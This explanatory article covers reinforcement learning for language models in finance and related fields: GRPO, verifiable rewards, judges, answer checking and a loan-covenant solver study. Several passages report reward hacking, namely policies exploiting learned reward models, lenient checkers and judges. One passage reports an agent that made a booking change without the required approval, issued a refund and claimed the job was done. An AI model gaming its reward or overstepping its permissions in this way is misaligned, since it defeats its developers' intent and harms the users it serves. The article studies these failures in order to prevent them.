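# Verifiable rewards and learned reward models for training language models in finance and other specialised fields

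## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, an outside grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the models have learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. By then, a model can already produce many answers to a question, some good and some bad, and reinforcement learning changes how often it produces each kind.

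The reward is a number, and training pushes the model towards whatever raises it, so its source matters a great deal. If the task is to work out a company's operating margin, a short program can compare the model's figure with the correct one. A reward that a program computes by a fixed rule is called a verifiable reward. If the task is to write a memo on whether to lend to that company, no such program exists. Developers then use either a learned reward model, a second model trained on human or machine labels to score answers, or a judge, a language model instructed to grade them. They may also give the grader a rubric, a written list of criteria. Finance has tasks of both sorts, often within one job, and so do medicine, law and the sciences.

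### The training loop

Training software draws a prompt, usually a question, from a dataset. The model, which researchers call the policy, writes several complete answers, called rollouts. These differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The grader gives every rollout a reward. The algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make rollouts with good rewards more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts and later returns to the old ones. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that reinforcement learning of this kind can go through the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary training on example answers makes one or two passes.

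The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings for one large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in total. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million graded answers, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

### From rewards to an update

DeepSeek's run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

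A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a company reports revenue of $480 million and operating profit of $60 million, and the prompt asks for its operating margin. The policy writes four answers. The first divides profit by revenue and correctly gets 12.5 per cent. The second divides profit by costs and gets 14.3 per cent, the third gives costs as a share of revenue (87.5 per cent), and the fourth divides revenue by profit and gets 8. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G in that calculation would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

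The algorithm next takes the ratio between a rollout's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones, multiplies it by the advantage, and adjusts the weights to increase the average of these products. Clipping keeps the change small by removing any gain from pushing the ratio too far from 1. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the fund manager Vanguard, sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. A penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself also limits the change. Every token of a rollout carries the same advantage, so if the reward depends only on the final answer (an outcome reward), a mistake at the end of nine correct lines of working makes those lines less likely too.

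Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm before GRPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each answer's reward with the group mean. This saves a lot of memory and computation, but it means GRPO can learn only from differences in reward within the group.

When all four answers are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, every reward equals the mean, and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so in practice the software sets the advantages to zero. Four right answers give the same result. Such a uniform group costs as much to produce as any other and teaches the policy nothing about the task. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance of a uniform group under a pass-or-fail reward is

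p^G + (1 − p)^G

When all the rollouts for a question receive the same reward, the group provides no training signal. For a hard question that the policy answers correctly with probability p = 0.1, the chance of this with eight rollouts is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At p = 0.5 it is below 0.01. Sixteen rollouts lower the chance on the hard question to about 0.19 but take twice the compute, and a question that the policy gets right one time in a hundred still yields uniform rewards 85 per cent of the time. The policy therefore gets the least training signal on the questions it is worst at, and little on those it almost always gets right.

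The waste can be far greater across a real dataset. Before training a small model to rewrite search queries, Bansal and colleagues sampled a group of eight rewrites for each question. With a pass-or-fail reward for finding a document that contained the answer, rewards varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups. With a graded reward that combined search results with experts' criteria, they varied within about 44 per cent. In a separate count, all eight rewrites failed in about 18 per cent of groups. If that count and the 6.5 per cent figure describe similar prompts, most groups without variation came from questions so easy that every rewrite passed. Variation alone was not enough to make training useful. A graded reward based only on search results varied within 41.4 per cent of groups, yet the trained model put an answering document in the top three for 71.94 per cent of questions, compared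 with 71.91 per cent without rewriting.

Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards questions whose rollouts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter. With pass-or-fail rewards, a lone success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Some researchers drop the division, but the textbook warns that this takes weight away from hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from.

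### From human preferences to programs

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but much of what people want from a machine has no score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) proposed learning the reward from human judgements. A person compares two stretches of the system's behaviour and marks the better one, and a model learns a reward that fits those choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers first trained GPT-3 on example answers, then trained a reward model to predict which of several outputs their labellers would prefer, and finally used PPO to train the language model to raise the predicted score. Labellers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights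 to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A program can check whether a sum is right more directly than a learned reward model can. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a program that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their 29,946 prompts were half mathematics problems with stored answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test, and they trained with PPO. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, their smaller model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the larger one's stayed at 93.5. The program's reward alone gave better results than combining it with a reward model's score.

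Rewarding language models for correct answers predates 2024; Lambert traces it to work from 2022. The team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" is broader because it also covers tasks with no stored answer, such as writing code, where many different programs can be correct and a set of tests can check them.

*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach popular. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit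 them in long runs.

DeepSeek-R1 still needed learned reward models for tasks that rules could not check. Its last training stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined rule-based rewards with learned scores for helpfulness and safety. The developers used the learned preference scores only in the final 400 steps because longer exposure could lead the model to exploit them. This stage raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3 and changed its mathematics score by less than two points. The ArenaHard gain is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because a language model grades the benchmark and DeepSeek used the benchmark's prompt format to produce the training labels for its helpfulness model.

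### Intended reward and actual reward

Every grader is a proxy for what its designer wants to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the grader gives. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that do not. Both rates depend on what the designer intends. If a rollout reaches the correct figure of 12.5 per cent through two errors that cancel out, it is a success when the designer wants a correct figure but a false positive when the designer wants sound reasoning.

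In the operating-margin example, suppose the correct rollout gives its answer as "0.125" but the program accepts only "12.5%". This false negative makes all four rewards 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group, though it isn't trained towards a wrong answer either. Now suppose the program accepts any text containing "12.5", and one of the wrong rollouts lists 8, 12.5, 14.3 and 87.5 per cent instead of giving a single answer. Two of the four rollouts now pass and each gets an advantage of 1, so training encourages listing as much as correct division. On a harder question that no rollout solves, one that lists several figures and happens to include the right one would be the only rollout to pass, and would get an advantage of 1.73.

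Errors of this second kind do more damage because the policy can reproduce them. When errors are random, a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, for instance, the expected difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.7, and the main effect is slower learning. By contrast, if the checker accepts a list of guesses, the policy can earn reward that way on question after question. This is called reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the intended task, or while getting worse at it. The policy need not intend to cheat because, as Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO strengthens whatever the checker accepts, and the formula for the advantage has no term for what the designer meant.

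### Why specialised fields are hard

School mathematics suits this method because each problem has one short answer. Problems in professional work often have several acceptable answers, and those answers are long. Two credit analysts can read the same accounts, weigh the same risks and write different memos that a bank would accept, but a program that used one memo as the reference answer would reject the other. A program could still check the ratios quoted in a memo, but rewarding only the ratios would give the model no training signal for the recommendation, which is what the bank is paying for.

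Even a task as narrow as rewriting a search query can be hard to grade. Bansal and colleagues point out that in a financial firm, the quality of a rewrite depends on regulatory detail, the firm's own vocabulary and the meaning of its documents. Only an expert can judge it, and the judgement is a matter of degree. Their experiment used general-knowledge questions, so it tests the method more than its fit to finance. They asked experts to grade roughly 100 rewrites, whereas a training run on the scale of DeepSeek's needs 5.3 million grades. At one minute per grade, one expert would need about 44 years of full-time work.

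For tasks without a reliable reward signal, DeepSeek had people write or correct example answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Progress has been uneven as a result, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". To train for longer on open-ended tasks, developers have to apply a small number of expert judgements to millions of rollouts, so they use a model to grade as the experts would. The policy then trains against that model's approximation of expert judgement, including its errors.

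## What makes an answer checkable by rule

A program can grade an answer without imitating an expert only if the task meets four conditions. Someone has to specify the correct result, or a test for it, before the policy answers. People in the field have to agree on how to compare an answer with that target. The program has to use little enough compute to run on every rollout. And a passing answer has to be one that does what the developer wants, which is often the hardest condition to meet in professional work.

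### The conditions applied to finance

A question about a company's operating margin for a past financial year has a fixed answer, because the figures are in its published accounts. A question about its market value needs a date, because the share price changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mint-Agent*, put a cut-off date in every time-sensitive question and keep a copy of each web page that might change. A date doesn't help when the answer is an opinion. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, give the example of a question about whether a company with certain debt ratios is at high risk of default within twelve months. The stored answer is yes, but the question sets no threshold for "high", so another analyst could answer no from the same ratios.

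Two accountants would agree that $60 million and $60,000,000 are the same answer, and a program can apply the same rule. They would have no such rule for a diligence memo, a report on a company that an investor may buy. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a post by Paper Instruments, which trains models for office work, lists these memos among the products that text-matching programs and software tests cannot check, because their quality often depends on judgement and taste.

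Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, but checking the value of a portfolio of complex derivatives might take ten minutes of simulation. At that rate, grading the 5.3 million answers of DeepSeek's run would take about 100 years of computer time. The developer could instead value each portfolio once, in advance, and store the result as a reference answer. This does not work if the policy is being trained to design the portfolio, because every rollout then needs its own valuation.

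If a user wants last year's revenue, an answer that matches the correct figure gives them everything they asked for. Checking a database query is less straightforward. Developers training a model to turn questions into queries commonly run its query and a reference query, then compare the results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, point out that matching results do not prove that two queries mean the same thing. For example, if a bank wants a list of loans more than 30 days overdue, a query for loans overdue by 30 days or more returns the same list whenever no loan is exactly 30 days late. That query would earn the full reward, even though it may return the wrong list next week.

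### Matching a reference answer

The most common checker is a program that compares the rollout's final answer with a stored reference answer. The prompt usually specifies a marked place for the final answer so that the program doesn't have to search the working for it. The program reads the number with its sign, unit and any scale word such as "million", converts it to the reference answer's unit, and accepts it if it is within a set tolerance of the reference.

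Units need care even in a simple case. If a company's operating margin rises from 12.4 to 13.1 per cent, the increase is 0.7 percentage points, or 70 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Relative to its starting level, the margin has risen by 0.7 / 12.4, or about 5.6 per cent.

| Answer | "By how many percentage points did the margin rise?" | "By what percentage did the margin rise?" | Exact text match with "0.7 percentage points" |
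|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percentage points | Right | Wrong | Accepts |
| 70 basis points | Right | Wrong | Rejects |
| 5.6% | Wrong | Right | Rejects |

For the question about percentage points, exact text matching wrongly rejects "70 basis points". Ignoring the units is worse, because the program still rejects 70 and also accepts "0.7 basis points", which is wrong by a factor of 100. If the question is "How much did the margin rise?", all three answers are defensible, and the developer should reword the question or store all three. Someone also has to decide whether to accept "0.7%", which people often write when they mean percentage points.

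The rule also needs a tolerance that accepts rounding differences but rejects wrong figures. Liu and colleagues show two correct answers that an exact match would reject: 13.12% where the reference is 13.1%, and "$46.18 billion" where it is 46184055450.1. These differ from their references by about 0.15 per cent and 0.009 per cent, so a tolerance of 0.2 per cent would accept both. A tolerance of 6 per cent would be far too wide for the margin example. With 13.1 as the reference, it would accept anything from about 12.3 to 13.9, including last year's 12.4, so the policy could earn a reward by reading the wrong column of the accounts.

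A tolerance that suits a margin may not suit a change in the margin, because subtracting two similar numbers magnifies the relative rounding error. If the unrounded margins were 12.44 and 13.06 per cent, the rise would be 0.62 points, or 5.0 per cent of the first margin. A policy that worked from the full accounts would miss a reference answer of 5.6 per cent calculated from the rounded margins, 12.4 and 13.1. It is safest to specify in the prompt which figures to use and how far to round.

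Benchmarks have different rules for units, rounding and answers in several parts, as Wang and colleagues record. FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, lets an answer omit the unit if the question gives it, but an answer in several parts scores only if every part is right. FinanceAgentBench, which also tests research, accepts reasonable rounding when the unit and order of magnitude agree. In an example of its rules, an answer with the right revenue and growth rate gets 0 because it gives the operating margin as 14.0 instead of 14.3 per cent. Both benchmarks use a language model to apply the rules. BizFinBench, a test of business analysis, uses scripts instead, with a separate comparison for each type of task.

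### Fin-R1, an early recipe

*Fin-R1* dates from March 2025, two months after *DeepSeek-R1*, and is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers led from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, in two stages. Their dataset had 60,091 examples in Chinese and English, including regulatory compliance, news sentiment, postgraduate exam questions and trading code. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and the answers. When a question had one right answer, the team kept only the examples whose answers matched it exactly. For open questions, a judge decided which examples to keep.

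The model first learned to imitate these examples (supervised fine-tuning). The second stage used GRPO on questions with a single stored answer, including some that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong. Each rollout could earn 1 point for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers and 1 point for a correct answer. Even if every answer in a group was wrong, the policy could still learn to use the markers, as long as some rollouts used them and others did not.

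Liu and colleagues call both rewards "rule-based", but only the format reward fits the definition of a verifiable reward. For the accuracy reward, they used another language model, Qwen2.5-Max, to judge whether the policy's answer meant the same as the reference answer. This judge can accept "$46.18 billion" as correct without a written rule for scale words, but it may not apply the same tolerance every time.

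The two-stage model averaged 75.2 on five financial benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for the original model and 78.2 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Training on worked examples alone gave 71.9 and reinforcement learning alone gave 67.8, so most of the gain came from the examples, and adding reinforcement learning raised the average by another 3.3 points. Without the examples, the model often wrote incoherent text. When asked for a price-earnings ratio, it produced a string of words that included "apple banana" and gave the wrong figure. On one benchmark, Ant_Finance, the original model scored 85.0, higher than every trained version. *RealFin* (2026), a later benchmark, tested the finished Fin-R1 and credited GRPO-style training with a marked improvement, a stronger claim than the earlier comparison supports.

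### Multiple-choice questions in medicine

Multiple-choice questions avoid nearly all the difficulty of matching answers, because the program only has to compare one letter with another. *Med-RLVR* (2025) used multiple-choice medical questions to train a 3-billion-parameter model that had been given no examples of reasoning. On questions like those in training, the model did about as well as one trained by supervised fine-tuning, and it was 8 percentage points more accurate on questions from a different source. It also began to write out reasoning before answering. *MedVLThinker* (2025) applied the same idea to medical questions with images.

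Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but a correct one is weaker evidence of ability. With four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight rollouts will be right by luck about 90 per cent of the time. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess. This luck averages out over many questions, unless the options share a pattern, such as the correct one usually being the longest. Even a high score only shows that the policy can pick a diagnosis from a short list, whereas a doctor has to think of the possibilities and decide which questions to ask the patient.

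Some finance tasks have answers that a rule can check. In one part of RFC-Bench, a benchmark on financial misinformation, the model reads a news paragraph that someone has altered and must say whether the alteration concerns the numbers, the direction, the tone or the cause. A script then compares the model's answer with the stored label. The score is reliable, but an analyst who suspects an article usually doesn't know whether anyone has altered it.

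### Checking stated constraints

Some tasks have no single correct answer to store, but the request contains rules that a program can test. The instruction-following half of the Tülu 3 prompts worked this way. In finance, a client might ask for ten bonds from an approved list, with no holding above 15 per cent and an average maturity below five years. Thousands of portfolios could meet these rules. To check a proposed one, the program looks up each bond, counts the holdings, checks that the weights add up to 100 per cent and that none exceeds 15 per cent, and calculates the weighted average maturity.

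A pass is enough for a client who wants only to stay within those limits, but not for one who also wants a good investment, because ten equal holdings in the weakest issuers on the list would get the same reward as a sensible selection. The developer can add limits on credit quality or on exposure to one industry. A solver (a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions) can test more complicated rules, such as those in loan agreements, but all these checks cover only what someone thought to write down.

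### Replaying a calculation

A program can repeat the calculation to catch errors that cancel out. If the policy gives an operating margin of 12.5 per cent, the program looks up the profit ($60 million) and revenue ($480 million) that the policy used and confirms that both belong to the right company and year. It then divides the profit by the revenue and compares the result with the policy's answer.

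Replay needs the policy's working in a form that a program can run. In *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), a language model first turns the agent's answer into a structured record. For each number, the record includes a word-for-word quotation from the source and the number's period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the source and contains the number, and discards it if not. If required evidence is missing, the system abstains instead of accepting the answer. These checks prevent the language model from inventing a source, but it can still attach the wrong year to a genuine quotation, and *FinVerify* does not separately measure the effect of such mistakes.

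*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) verifies different types of claim in different ways. If an agent states that a savings goal is $20,000, a program fetches the stored value and compares the two. If the claim involves interpretation, a separate language model is given only the claim and the cited passage, and assesses whether the passage supports the claim. A rule may therefore be able to check only some of the claims in an answer.

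In August 2026, Wang and colleagues based their training on replay. Their software collects company filings, exchange records and official economic data, and records the company, period, value, unit and exact location of each fact it extracts. It then generates a question, a derivation and an answer from a chosen set of these facts. A question enters the training set only if every fact in the derivation comes from that set, replaying the derivation gives the stored answer, and the evidence allows no other answer. The last requirement should exclude ambiguous questions such as "How much did the margin rise?"

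The reward for one rollout multiplies three checks, each of which gives 0 or 1:

R = A × S × C

A is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, S is 1 if the cited evidence supports every important premise, and C is 1 if the derivation replays correctly with consistent periods and units. In the margin example, a rollout that answers "0.7 percentage points" but takes its figures from another company's accounts scores 1 on A but 0 on S. A rollout that cites the right accounts but sets out a faulty calculation and still answers 0.7 scores 0 on C. The policy can earn the reward with a different derivation from the stored one, as long as it is grounded, consistent and reaches the right answer.

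For longer research tasks, the policy has to find the evidence itself. To receive the reward, it must again produce a correct answer and a recoverable path to it, and must also use valid actions and respect the cut-off date.

Rollouts also earn a stricter reward less often. Suppose 40 per cent of rollouts give the right answer but only 22 per cent pass all three checks. In groups of eight, the chance that every rollout gets the same reward rises from about 2 to 14 per cent. Wang and colleagues limit this waste by starting with supervised fine-tuning, then updating the policy only on groups with both passes and failures. They define the checks by formula but do not explain how software extracts premises and operations from a derivation written in ordinary language. If a language model does the extraction, its mistakes affect the reward, as in *FinVerify*.

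The method produced two models, Mint-Cu with 9 billion parameters and Mint-Ag with 27 billion. The table shows their scores, in per cent, beside those of the best other system in the same comparison.

| Benchmark | Mint-Cu | Mint-Ag | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BizFinBench | 53.86 | 55.71 | 51.57 (GPT-5.6-Sol) |
| FinanceBench, questions on company filings | 90.00 | 91.33 | 90.00 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
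| RFC-Bench, type of misinformation | 96.67 | 98.33 | 95.33 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| FinanceAgentBench v1.1 | 68.00 | 76.00 | 72.00 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash; Cursor with Composer 2.5) |
| FinanceAgentBench v2 | 41.98 | 60.49 | 56.79 (GPT-5.6-Sol) |
| FinSearchComp T2 | 69.86 | 89.04 | 81.74 (Cursor with Grok 4.5) |
| FinSearchComp T3 | 34.88 | 54.07 | 54.07 (Codex with GPT-5.6) |

These are strong results for models of this size, though some of the leads are small. The tests used only the public questions of FinanceAgentBench, 50 in v1.1 and 27 in v2, so Mint-Ag led by two questions on v1.1 and by an average of one on v2.

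The scores also do not isolate the effect of the reward. Training included worked examples, larger models' assessments of the models' decisions and a merger of two specialist versions, and the paper gives no scores for the original Qwen models. Its only comparison between stages concerns the merger. Measuring what evidence and replay add would require training the same fine-tuned model twice, once with A alone and once with A × S × C. The error analysis gives some reason to doubt the reward's effect. On FinanceAgentBench v2, Mint-Cu's most common failure was missing evidence or extracting the wrong evidence, which happened on 18.5 per cent of questions even though its training had rewarded well-supported answers.

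### Inspecting the final state of a database

When the task is an action, such as making a payment or changing a booking, the program can check the resulting records instead of what the agent writes. A bank transfer passes if the right amount has moved once between the right accounts and nothing else has changed. Checking the balance catches an agent that pays twice, even if its message to the customer is good.

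In October, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presented Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which applies this idea to customer service and office support. It gives the agent an isolated copy of a business's systems and a simulated user who answers questions. When the agent stops, a program written for that task examines the database. The program accepts any valid route to the result but rejects wrong, missing or extra changes (Guy, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*). Some tasks also test the agent's final message. The benchmark's 507 tasks come from businesses including shops, hotels, car insurers and an online bank.

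Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made real changes, so its closing message would have been a poor basis for reward. Repeating each task 20 times also showed that some successes were unreliable. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50 per cent of single attempts, but it passed only 47.53 per cent of tasks on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.37 and 17.60 per cent.

Microsoft then used the check as a reward. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to exchange a hotel suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking, which needs a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. An agent that did nothing would also have left them alone,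 so the program must check for missing actions as well as forbidden ones.

Across the benchmark, the number of tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, adds that success on a single attempt rose from 51.70 to 60.78 per cent, while the number of tasks passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, but did not widen the range it could do. This is consistent with the choice of training data, since Microsoft used GRPO on 187 tasks that the original model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

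It is uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other work. Microsoft's post describes the benchmark as outside the range of the training tasks, but PyTorchKR found that, according to the project's own documentation, the test tasks were new but came from the same kinds of business workflow as the training tasks. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks, so outsiders cannot check this by comparing them with the benchmark.

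## Loan covenants: solver tests compared with a judge

The Mint models and Microsoft's customer-service model each learned from a single kind of reward, so their scores don't show whether a judge would have worked as well. Hall and Eiers (November 2026) made that comparison in *FormaFin* on a corporate lending task. They trained the same small model on the same contract clauses and changed only the reward. The model was more accurate when the reward came from a program that tested its output against the numbers in the clause than when it came from a judge.

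### What a covenant requires

A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower must meet until it has repaid the loan. A common one limits total debt to a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Each quarter the borrower sends the lender a certificate with its latest figures, and the lender checks them against the limit.

Breaching a covenant counts as a default even if the borrower has never missed a payment, and it lets the lender renegotiate the loan or demand early repayment. *The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2020) finds that borrowers breached a covenant on roughly a third of the bank loans in its data in 2008–09. *Monetary Policy Exposure of Banks and Loan Contracting* (Degerli and Wang, 2026) reports that banks whose lending capacity falls most when interest rates rise write stricter covenants, which gives them room to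 cut credit they have already promised.

Breaches have also driven the recent rise in defaults on private credit, meaning loans from non-bank lenders such as investment funds. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that defaults rose from 0.8 to 1.5 per cent of outstanding principal in the third quarter of 2026, and that covenants accounted for about 98 per cent of the increase. Many breaches end with the lender waiving or amending the covenant. Once the clause is clear, arithmetic is enough to establish a breach, but the lender needs judgement to decide how to respond. *FormaFin* covers only the reading of the clause and the arithmetic.

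Suppose a company has debt of $240 million and earnings of $100 million, and its covenant limits debt to 3.0 times earnings. The ratio is 2.4, so the company complies. The lender also wants to know how close it is to a breach:

- Earnings can fall to 240 / 3.0 = $80 million, so the earnings cushion is 20 per cent.
- Debt can rise to 3.0 × 100 = $300 million, so the debt capacity is $60 million.

If debt were $303 million, the ratio would be 3.03, which would breach the covenant. Earnings would have to rise by 1 per cent, to $101 million, to cure the breach, so the cushion would be −1 per cent.

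### Writing the rule once

A language model can read the clause and the certificate and answer directly, but it is least accurate in the cases that matter most, where the borrower is slightly past the limit. Llama-3.3-70B answered 94.6 per cent of questions correctly when earnings could fall by 20 per cent before a breach, but only 52.2 per cent when the borrower was 1 to 5 per cent past the limit. In the latter cases, it identified the breach 83.2 per cent of the time but calculated the negative cushion correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time.

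Hall and Eiers instead train a model to translate each clause into a formula, once. Ordinary software then applies the formula to every new certificate. For the example, the formula is

debt ≤ 3.0 × earnings

If the limit tightens to 2.5 at the start of 2027, the formula also needs the date:

(date before 1 January 2027 and debt ≤ 3.0 × earnings) or (date from 1 January 2027 and debt ≤ 2.5 × earnings)

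Formulas like these, which combine true-or-false conditions with arithmetic, belong to a branch of logic called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). A formula is satisfiable if some values of its unknowns make it true, and Hall and Eiers check this with Z3, a solver from Microsoft. If the certificate is complete, Z3 finds either that the formula holds, so the borrower complies, or that it cannot hold, so the borrower is in breach. If the certificate omits earnings, debt of $240 million is compatible with either result, so the status is undetermined. To find the cushion or the debt capacity, the software varies earnings or debt until the status changes.

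Every formula must use a fixed list of parameters: one number for each reported figure, the reporting date, and a true-or-false value for each event that changes a limit. Without that list, the software could not match a certificate's figures to the formula.

Lenders often cannot send confidential figures to an outside company's model, so Hall and Eiers trained models small enough to run on a lender's own computers. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion parameters. Before training, it scored 53.2 per cent when it wrote formulas and 64.8 per cent when it answered directly, and 61 of its 143 formulas were unusable.

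### A reward from the limits in the clause

In the first of three training stages, distillation, the small model learned to imitate a stronger teacher model. The teacher wrote formulas for 1,000 clauses. Z3 rejected 48 that it could not parse, a second check rejected 15 with parameters that did not come from the clause, and another model rejected 123 as unfaithful to the text. A further 25 were missing or too long. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 789 raised the small model's score to 85.8 per cent.

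The second stage was reinforcement learning on 828 other clauses for which nobody had written a correct formula. Hall and Eiers did not need one, because a covenant states its own limit and a correct formula has to change its verdict there. The teacher listed each clause's limits, dates and conditions, and the researchers kept only clauses where every listed limit and date appeared in the text. Z3 then tested each formula at the limit and 2 per cent either side of it.

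For a clause that requires a ratio of "not more than 3.0 to 1.0", the test values are 2.94, 3.0 and 3.06. The formula must be satisfiable at 2.94 and 3.0, and unsatisfiable at 3.06. If the limit varies with the date or an event, Z3 repeats the tests for each case in which it applies. A formula that does not parse or that departs from the parameter list earns 0. Any other formula earns

r = 0.3 + 0.7 × (share of tests passed)

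The policy writes four formulas for each clause, and GRPO compares their rewards. One possible group is:

| Formula | 2.94 | 3.0 | 3.06 | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt ≤ 3.0 × earnings | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | 1 |
| debt < 3.0 × earnings | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.77 | 0 |
| debt ≤ 3.5 × earnings | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.77 | 0 |
| Missing bracket, does not parse | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

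The graded reward gives the four formulas advantages of about 0.97, 0.35, 0.35 and −1.68, so training also makes the two near misses more likely, because they score higher than the formula that does not parse. Once every formula in a group parses, the near misses fall below the average and training makes them less likely. The all-or-nothing reward favours only the correct formula from the start.

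Z3's verdicts are more dependable than the choice of tests. *Re:Form* (2025) notes that a program verifier built on Z3 may fail to confirm something valid but will not accept something invalid. That guarantee covers only the question given to the solver. For example, a formula with a limit of 3.05 would pass all three tests because none of them uses a value between 3.0 and 3.06, although a model that copies its limits from the clause is unlikely to write 3.05.

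### The comparison

Hall and Eiers built the CovenantBench benchmark from credit agreements that US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has 143 clauses from 108 agreements, and none of the borrowers appears in the training data. Software generated 1,064 certificates with borrowers at set distances from their limits, from 5 per cent beyond the limit to 20 per cent within it, along with some that lacked a figure. The 2,527 questions cover the status, the earnings cushion and the debt capacity.

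The judge's reward follows *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to translate mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The policy earned 1 if its translation compiled and a judge found it faithful to the original, and 0 otherwise. Both conditions were needed, because the policy learned to write the same trivial statement for every problem without the judge, and copied out the original English without the compiler. *FormaFin* gave a formula a reward of 1 if it used only parameters on the list and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged it consistent with the clause.

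| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on CovenantBench |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 85.8% |
| Then a judge's reward | 91.4% |
| Then solver tests, graded reward | 94.8% |
| Then solver tests, all-or-nothing reward | 95.0% |

The model, clauses, clause order, number of steps and random seeds were the same for all three rewards. The three models improved equally for the first 250 of 1,000 steps. The model trained with the judge then stalled near 91 per cent, while the other two reached about 95 per cent. The judge's reward therefore helped correct the larger mistakes but stopped helping when only small ones were left.

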